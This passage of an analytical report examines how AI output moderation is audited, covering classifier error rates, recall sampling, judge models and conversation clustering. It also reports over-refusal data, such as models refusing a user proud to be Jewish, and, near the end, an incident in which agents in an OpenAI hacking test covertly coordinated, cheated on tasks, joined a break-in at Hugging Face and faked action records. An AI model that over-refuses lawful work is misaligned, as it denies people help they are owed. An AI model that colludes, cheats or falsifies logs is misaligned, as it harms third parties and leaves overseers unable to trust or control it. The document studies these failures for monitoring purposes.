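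In August, Anthropic cut the biology interventions by about 85%. Rather than only moving the threshold, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Moving the threshold trades false positives against missed detections along the same ROC curve, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. The improvement suggests that most of the original blocking was avoidable in principle, though not necessarily at launch. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it doesn't report recall before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of them.

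According to a help page from Anthropic, the company charges for requests blocked before any output in biology and two other categories, but not in the rest. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which is sensible, but users who are wrongly blocked there still pay for a request that produced no output.

Hiding safeguards is worse, because users can't contest a block they don't know about. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible because this let it target them narrowly, with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made them visible.

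The argument for strictness is much weaker for controversial but lawful speech. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. The models themselves refused, rather than a separate classifier, but the burden on users is the same. One model, Llama-3-8B, refused to help create a website for debate "with a focus on freedom of speech".

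Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Even so, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a system is safe.

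If people can't agree on how serious each kind of error is, an operator can instead cap the false positive rate, as Jabarian and Imas propose for AI-text detectors. Even at a rate of 0.5%, someone who receives 20 acceptable outputs a day would have about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block in a month, if errors were independent. At 0.05%, the chance would be 26%.

A cap on the overall rate of mistaken refusals can also leave one group with most of the mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B refused to answer a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. If harmless messages that refer to Jewish people made up 3% of a service's traffic, an operator could refuse 16% of them and still meet an overall cap of 0.5%, provided it made almost no mistakes elsewhere. The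 cap should therefore apply to each group separately.

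## Measuring what the review misses

The examples in the previous section used an assumed recall of 95%. A real operator has to measure recall, which takes far more work than measuring precision.

To measure precision, people read a sample of flagged outputs. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier flags 59,450 of the imagined service's outputs a day, 16% of them correctly. One person could read 1,000 of those flagged outputs in about a day and estimate that percentage to within roughly 2 percentage points. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the 500 breaches that the classifier missed. These make up about one in 20,000 of the 9.94 million unflagged outputs, so a person sampling at random would have to read about 200,000 to find ten. At 30 seconds each, that would take 208 working days.

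Even then, the estimate would be rough. With ten breaches found, the 95% confidence interval for the number of breaches missed that day would be about 240 to 920, so recall could be between 91% and 98%.

Even if people at Anthropic read every transcript that its monitors flag, instead of the 50 or so a week that Pistillo and colleagues report, they wouldn't learn what the monitors had missed. User reports aren't a good guide to this either. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

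### Sampling by score band

If a classifier ranks outputs reasonably well, most of the breaches it misses will score just below the threshold. The operator can find more of them by reading a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged outputs, and can then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 450 of the 500 misses are among the 140,550 unflagged outputs with the highest scores, though the operator doesn't know this.

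| Band | Outputs | Missed breaches | Outputs read | Breaches found | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 140,550 | 450 | 10,000 | 32 | 14 |
| All other scores | 9,800,000 | 50 | 27,000 | Usually 0 | 363 |

People read about one in 14 of the high-scoring outputs, so each breach they find there counts as about 14. Finding 32 breaches therefore gives an estimate of about 450. On average, these 37,000 readings give as precise an estimate as 200,000 random ones would, and they take 39 working days instead of 208.

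Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that even the lowest-scoring items can be drawn. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Dobi and colleagues then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. Pinterest uses the method to estimate what share of views went to violating content, but the same sampling also works for estimating what a filter missed among unflagged outputs.

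The scores only guide the sampling, so poor scores make the audit less efficient but don't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the confidence interval became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the interval. Raising them to the fourth power made it almost three times as wide as using them unchanged.

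The method assumes that every output has a known chance of selection above zero. An output missing from the logs has no chance of selection, and Anthropic's first search for agents that had reached the internet overlooked an incident for that reason. The method also assumes that the human labels are right. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable output in 10,000 as a breach, they would make about three such mistakes in the lower band, and the estimated number of misses would be too high by roughly 1,000. A second person should therefore check every breach found in that band.

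### When an audit finds nothing

If an audit of *n* random outputs finds no breaches, it rules out a prevalence above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of finding no breaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ when a share *p* of all outputs are breaches, and this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

If 3,000 random outputs contain no breaches, the prevalence could still be 0.1%, or 10,000 breaches a day for the imagined service. Finding no breaches in a sample of that size is therefore compatible with all of the service's problems.

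Sampling by score saves a lot of work if the scores are good, but it offers less protection than a random audit against breaches that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, such as hateful uses of the juice box emoji. By the same rule, if reviewers find nothing in 27,000 low-scoring outputs, there could still be one breach in every 9,000, or about 1,090 in that band, and recall could be as low as 86%. A random audit of 200,000 outputs would have included about 197,000 from the same band, and finding nothing there would have limited the number of breaches to about 150.

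*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 of its test conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, none of which had been caught by the automated check that decides whether a conversation passes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 13% on the check's recall for such defects.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

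An operator that knows its classifier's error rates can also work backwards from the share of outputs it flags. That share consists of correct flags and false ones:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. On the imagined service, the flag rate is 0.5945%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.5% leaves 0.0945%, and dividing by 94.5% gives the true prevalence of 0.1%.

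If the false positive rate is actually 0.6%, the same flag rate gives a prevalence of about −0.006%, which is impossible. Breaches account for so few of the flags that a small error in the estimated number of false flags is larger than the number of correct ones.

The correction can therefore need more human labels than measuring prevalence directly from a random sample. To estimate the imagined service's prevalence to within a fifth, people could label about 96,000 random outputs. For the correction to be as precise, they would have to label more than 500,000 acceptable outputs to estimate the false positive rate alone. If that rate were 0.05%, fewer than 60,000 labels would be enough, and the correction would be the better choice.

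Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with real judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For a given number of human labels, none of the seven gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark.

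Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI recommenders recommend only items from a given catalogue. For a film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative estimates to zero. A reader could mistake that zero for evidence that there were no errors, so an operator that does this should say so and publish the confidence interval.

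The correction does not work if the check never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that their flag rate of zero gave no information about how many conversations were faulty.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. In its simplest form, it takes the machine's flag rate over all outputs and adjusts it by the average difference between human and machine verdicts on a random sample. A refined version, PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, starts from the human labels instead:

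estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate over all outputs − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 100,000 random outputs and find 90 breaches, or 0.09%. The classifier flagged 0.56% of that sample but 0.5945% of all outputs, so the sample probably also contains a smaller share of breaches than the full set. With λ set to 0.16, the estimated breach rate rises to about 0.0955%.

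λ determines how much the machine's verdicts count, and the method chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. On the imagined service the gain is small, because most flags are false. The 100,000 human labels become as useful as about 118,000. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, they would be as useful as about 265,000.

The labelled sample has to resemble live traffic. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if breaches are more common in the sample than in the traffic, as they are in most test sets. The Rogan–Gladen correction works even when breach rates differ, but only if the classifier's error rates are the same in the sample and the traffic.

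### Checking the judge

Judge models now supply many of the labels that audits depend on, because they are much cheaper than people. Pinterest, for example, cut its cost per label by about 95%. An operator that uses a judge this way should test it, like any other measuring instrument, against known values of what it is supposed to measure.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) shows that agreement can depend on what is being judged. The study tested models on harmful questions, with and without documents containing the answers. A judge model decided whether each response matched a reference answer, and on 100 examples it agreed with human labels almost perfectly (kappa 0.90–0.92). That result covers only factual accuracy. Kappa was lower, at 0.71–0.73, when a judge classified the type of refusal. Three safety classifiers, which decided whether responses were harmful, agreed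 with one another at only 0.47–0.66.

Much of this disagreement was not visible in the three classifiers' totals. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. For questions about fraud, however, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 15% and WildGuard about 16%, while ShieldGemma, which was checking four policies that don't cover fraud, flagged 0.2%.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar split in their audit of refusals, published in May 2026. Their two judge models agreed closely on how often 21 models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often those models complied with harmful ones (0.36). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, about ten times as high. The judges disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

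One of the researchers also reviewed 50 disagreements and sided with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. These add up to more than 50, so the researcher must have counted agreement more loosely than disagreement, and the check doesn't show which judge is right about harm.

Judges that disagree about how much of a generator's output is unsafe may still agree about which of two generators is safer. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures and had four safety classifiers assess the generated images. When the training collection had no unsafe pictures, the share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. But all four classifiers labelled a larger share unsafe when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, and a still larger share at 5%. An operator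 can therefore have some confidence that a new version is safer than the last if several judges label less of its output unsafe, even when the operator can't trust any of their percentages.

To validate a judge, Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers every category and includes uncertain cases. People should also review outputs that the judge didn't flag, since otherwise its misses go unnoticed. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before making their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which probably made people agree with it more often.

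The same study shows that a judge can be adequate for estimating a rate but poor at deciding individual cases. The judge got 24 verdicts wrong, but its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives, so the estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points. If an operator used those verdicts to block outputs, each of the 24 errors would lead to a wrong decision.

### Planted test cases

An operator can measure recall with much less work by planting breaches itself, because it knows where they are. If it plants 400 in a month and the review catches 380, recall on those cases is 95%, give or take 2 percentage points. Measuring recall that precisely from live traffic would require hundreds of thousands of readings.

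Planted cases can test human reviewers in the same way that images of fictitious weapons on X-ray feeds test US airport screeners. If five of the 960 outputs a reviewer checks each shift are planted, a month provides about 100 planted cases. For a reviewer who catches 85% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify serious problems but not to rank reviewers.

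Auditors need such tests too. Someone who reads 20,000 acceptable outputs for every breach may well overlook the breach, as most of Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command planted among their permission prompts. If auditors of the imagined service notice only 70% of the missed breaches in their sample, they will estimate 350 misses instead of 500 and overestimate the review's recall, at 96.4%. An operator that has measured the auditors' own recall can correct the estimate of misses by dividing it by 0.7.

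A test of an automated reviewer should start where real outputs enter the system and end with the action that is supposed to follow. The judge model noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 later test conversations with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent. It described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation in 114 of those 125, but its scoring sheet had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". None of these notes stopped a conversation, because the final check mainly looked for crashes and missing replies and didn't use the judge's scores. A test of the judge alone might have gone quite well, but a planted faulty order would have passed the whole review and revealed that the judge's scores weren't connected to the final check.

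Planted cases measure recall only on the kinds of breach that somebody thought to plant. They may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if a language model wrote them all in the same style. Reusing real misses from earlier audits, with the details changed, makes planted cases more realistic. The operator has to remove planted cases before they lead to a suspended account or a police report. Operators can't use this method for child abuse images, because they can't lawfully create or keep them for this purpose.

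### Error rates that companies publish

Companies that report under the EU's Digital Services Act must now use common templates. The largest platforms and search engines first used them for July to December 2025, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Those reports were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). For other services, the first full cycle covers 2026, so they will report in 2027.

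A common template makes reports easier to compare, but readers still need to know what an error rate counts. Suppose 600 users of the imagined service appeal against a day's blocks. The classifier had wrongly blocked 500 of them, and the operator reverses 400 decisions. All of these figures would then be true:

| What the operator counts | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, as a share of all outputs | 0.5% |
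| Reversed blocks, as a share of all blocks | 0.7% |
| Missed breaches, as a share of all breaches | 5% |
| Reversed blocks, as a share of appeals | 67% |
| Wrong blocks, as a share of all blocks | 84% |

The operator can calculate the second and fourth from its own records. The others require someone to check outputs that nobody complained about, and only they measure how often the classifier is wrong. If a company publishes only the 0.7%, that figure may therefore reflect how few people appeal.

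The share of a platform's decisions overturned on appeal can overstate or understate its error rate. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. People are more likely to contest a decision when they think they have a good case, so this figure can't be applied to all moderation decisions. If a platform made appeals more tedious, only the most determined users would persist, and the overturned share could rise even if its decisions were no worse. Appeals against blocks also leave out the breaches that a platform missed.

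### How accuracy measured once goes out of date

A measurement describes one classifier checking one generator's outputs, for one group of users, under one version of the rules. The measurement can become inaccurate if any of these changes.

A judge's error rates may change when the generator is replaced. Fiedler had the same judge model mark biology answers from two models and calculated the judge's recall minus its false positive rate, the number the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by. It was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. In one test, applying the error rates measured on one model to both led to a confident finding that the better model was worse.

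The imagined service could make a similar mistake. Suppose a new generator doubles the prevalence to 0.2%, but its acceptable outputs look less suspicious, so the false positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The flag rate falls only slightly, from 0.5945% to 0.5892%. If the operator keeps using the old error rates, it will conclude that the prevalence has fallen to 0.094%, even though breaches have doubled to 20,000 a day.

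Users also learn to leave a celebrity's name out of a prompt, or invent a new code for an insult. The classifier's score on an old test set stays the same while its recall on live traffic drops. When the operator changes its rules, some old reference labels become wrong. Pinterest therefore records which version of a policy each label belongs to and periodically relabels older items. It also keeps the same version of the judge model where it can, because suppliers update their models.

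When to measure again depends more on these changes than on the calendar. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again whenever the judge model changes, and the same should apply to a new generator, threshold or rule. Detecting gradual changes requires regular measurement. Pinterest measures prevalence daily and has people review a random part of each day's sample. A smaller operator could plant 400 cases a month and compare each month with the last, which would reveal a fall in recall from 95% to 90% about three times in four. A new audit by score band each quarter would take nearly two-thirds of one person's time, which seems reasonable for a service of this size.

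### What a checkable compliance claim has to state

Nobody can check the claim "our filter is 95% accurate", because it leaves out almost everything needed to repeat the measurement. A checkable claim about the imagined service's rule on intimate images could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Version 4 of the published rule on intimate images, with its exceptions |
| System | The versions of the generator and classifier, and the threshold |
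| Outputs covered | Everything generated from 1 to 30 November, including through developers' accounts |
| Sample | 1,000 flagged outputs, 10,000 high-scoring unflagged ones and 27,000 others, drawn at random within each group |
| Reference labels | Trained reviewers who couldn't see the classifier's verdicts; a second reviewer checked every breach; reviewers caught 90% of planted cases |
| Results | Recall 95%, possibly as low as 86%; false positive rate 0.5%; precision 16% |
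| Differences | Recall by severity grade and by language of the prompt, with the number of breaches behind each figure |
| No verdict | Outputs that the classifier failed to score count as flagged |
| Next audit | After any change to the rule or system, and by the end of February at the latest |

The operator should also keep the sampled outputs, as far as the law allows, with their labels and each output's probability of selection. Dobi and colleagues store such a record for every daily run so that others can trace any published number. With this record, an outside auditor could relabel a few hundred outputs and find out in a day or two whether the operator's reviewers had judged them correctly.

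## Finding harm that no single output shows

Auditors can find outputs that the review should have blocked, but they can't find harm that doesn't appear in any single output, because they would pass each output too.

Sometimes the harm depends on a fact outside the output. For example, a restaurant review written by a chatbot that praises the fish and the friendly waiter is honest if the user ate there, but deceives readers if the user owns the restaurant. An output also usually doesn't show whether someone consented or how old the reader is.

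Harm can also build up over many outputs. A man complains to a chatbot about his sister every evening, and every reply is sympathetic. A reviewer would pass each reply, but after three months of reading that he is right, the man stops speaking to her.

Harm may also be spread over many accounts or agents. Suppose 10,000 accounts each ask for one letter to the city council objecting to a bus lane, each in the name of a resident who doesn't exist. That would be as many letters as the imagined service has breaches in a day. Its measured recall would stay at 95%, because auditors reading one letter at a time would label each one acceptable.

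Approving outputs one at a time can't guarantee that they are harmless together. Formal work on filtering shows this, including a 2023 paper by David Glukhov and colleagues on censoring language models.

### Whole conversations and accounts

A judge model that reads a whole conversation can detect that every reply took the man's side. This takes more compute than judging each reply separately. If the judge rereads the conversation after each of 40 replies, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 replies instead of 40. Checking after every tenth reply cuts that to 100 and is probably frequent enough for harm that develops slowly. If the man starts a new conversation every evening, the judge also needs his account history.

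An account's history can sometimes supply a missing fact. Someone who has asked for 30 glowing reviews of the same restaurant is probably not an ordinary diner.

Operators can also count flags per account, but heavy users accumulate false flags. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who receives 20 acceptable outputs a day would get about three false flags a month. If the imagined service had 500,000 such users and errors were independent, about 550 of them would get ten or more flags in a month by chance, and probably none would reach 15. In practice the errors aren't independent, and a crime novelist may get 15 false flags in a week, so a person should review the account before the operator closes it.

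None of this would reveal the letters about the bus lane, because no single account did anything unusual. To find them, the operator has to compare accounts with one another.

### Grouping conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find such patterns without having analysts read people's messages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
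2. Another model turns one of the answers, such as the topic, into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers.
3. Software sorts the conversations into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description.
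5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings and displays them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by, for example, the share of requests that Claude refused.

Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, covering the imagined service's 10 million daily outputs would cost about $4,900 a day if each were a separate conversation. Covering only a sample would cost much less.

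The 10,000 letters would probably show up as a surprisingly large group about one bus lane. Anthropic found something similar when many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke its policy, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. A large group is only a reason to investigate, since a school class with the same homework could produce one too. Anthropic doesn't act against accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

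Grouping conversations can also reveal a classifier's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share of the group that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

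Clio is a poor tool for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. It also can't prove that a pattern is absent.

### Clio's successor

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions and apply them to about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only descriptions and counts. Anthropic also passes any patterns of misuse to its safeguards team.

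A badly worded question can produce false results that are hard to notice, because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The instructions for describing groups also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. An operator using such a tool to count harmful conversations could therefore badly overestimate their number. Anthropic recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer, or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

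The research groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. This helped, but WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. An operator reviewing its own service could have a few authorised people check the model's answers against a small sample of real conversations, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

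### The privacy objection

When used for research, Clio protects privacy in several ways. Its models leave private details out of their answers and descriptions. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any descriptions that still reveal private information.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and it can link the results to accounts. It needs that link to remove a spammer, but "patterns, not people" describes the research use much better than the safety use. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and some of them may read flagged conversations.

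Even the research protections may fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and nearly all their confident identifications were right. The model that checks descriptions for private information missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the collection was larger.

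Anthropic's main reply is an outside audit, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks with the descriptions it planned to publish and couldn't identify any users. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. It also considered whether outsiders could plant conversations to expose someone else's. It calls this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, since the outsiders wouldn't know when Anthropic would take its sample or what it would ask.

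Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They argue that auditors should assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today. The audit and the attack tested different things, so both results can be right. The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published descriptions will learn little about individuals, but it doesn't show that the system protects against someone who also adds conversations.

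A formal privacy guarantee would be stronger, because it sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the operator publishes. Annamalai and colleagues name Urania as a system that offers one. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. Privacy protections can also make abuse harder to find. A minimum of 50 accounts per group would hide a fraud that used 30, so an operator may need separate rules for publishing patterns and for investigating abuse.

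### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The example of the man and his sister relies on the assumption that many mild replies can change how someone thinks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this assumption for political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had US voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of those voters into groups for another eight weeks.

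One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation had a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Change in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
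|---|---|---|
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Average of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the 1-point change could easily be due to chance. The three-question average did show a small effect, but only just reached statistical significance.

The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in an average of only two or three conversations per person over the whole period. It never raised the subject with 40% of the group, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy.

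That explains only part of the difference. If the covert chatbot influenced only the 60% who encountered the subject, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

These results should reduce the fear of slow influence, at least on subjects that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about a subject that a user raises every evening, such as a quarrel with a sister. They also suggest that operators should look for open persuasion first, since it worked far better and a reviewer can recognise it in a single conversation. The easiest way to find the covert persuasion would have been to read the chatbot's hidden instructions.

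### The agents' message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

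METR's investigation didn't cover how OpenAI discovered the board, but OpenAI published its own account. Agents had used earlier boards since May, and there were several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board | Agents continued to use such boards |
| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents using a board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
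| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the software service unavailable | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

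Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know that the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

A single transcript could have revealed the shared message board, though not how large the problem was. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which would have told any reader that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, not on research runs like these.

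METR started with about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and remained very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. It later received a much fuller set, about 1,300 transcripts in total, and traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. This revealed large joint projects, including one in which an agent directed work involving hundreds of others.

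The analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained records of actions that the agents under investigation had faked. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they are a good reason to compare transcripts with records from other systems.

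OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research runs. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed the board, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. An alert in June also hadn't stopped the test, so OpenAI added a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

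An operator could notice a problem of this size with a less detailed analysis than METR's. It could use a judge model to check every transcript for one behavior, such as exchanging information with another agent, and count the transcripts flagged. Suppose 1,200 of 30,000 agents used the board, and the judge had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It would flag about 1,280 transcripts, compared with about 150 if all the agents had worked alone.
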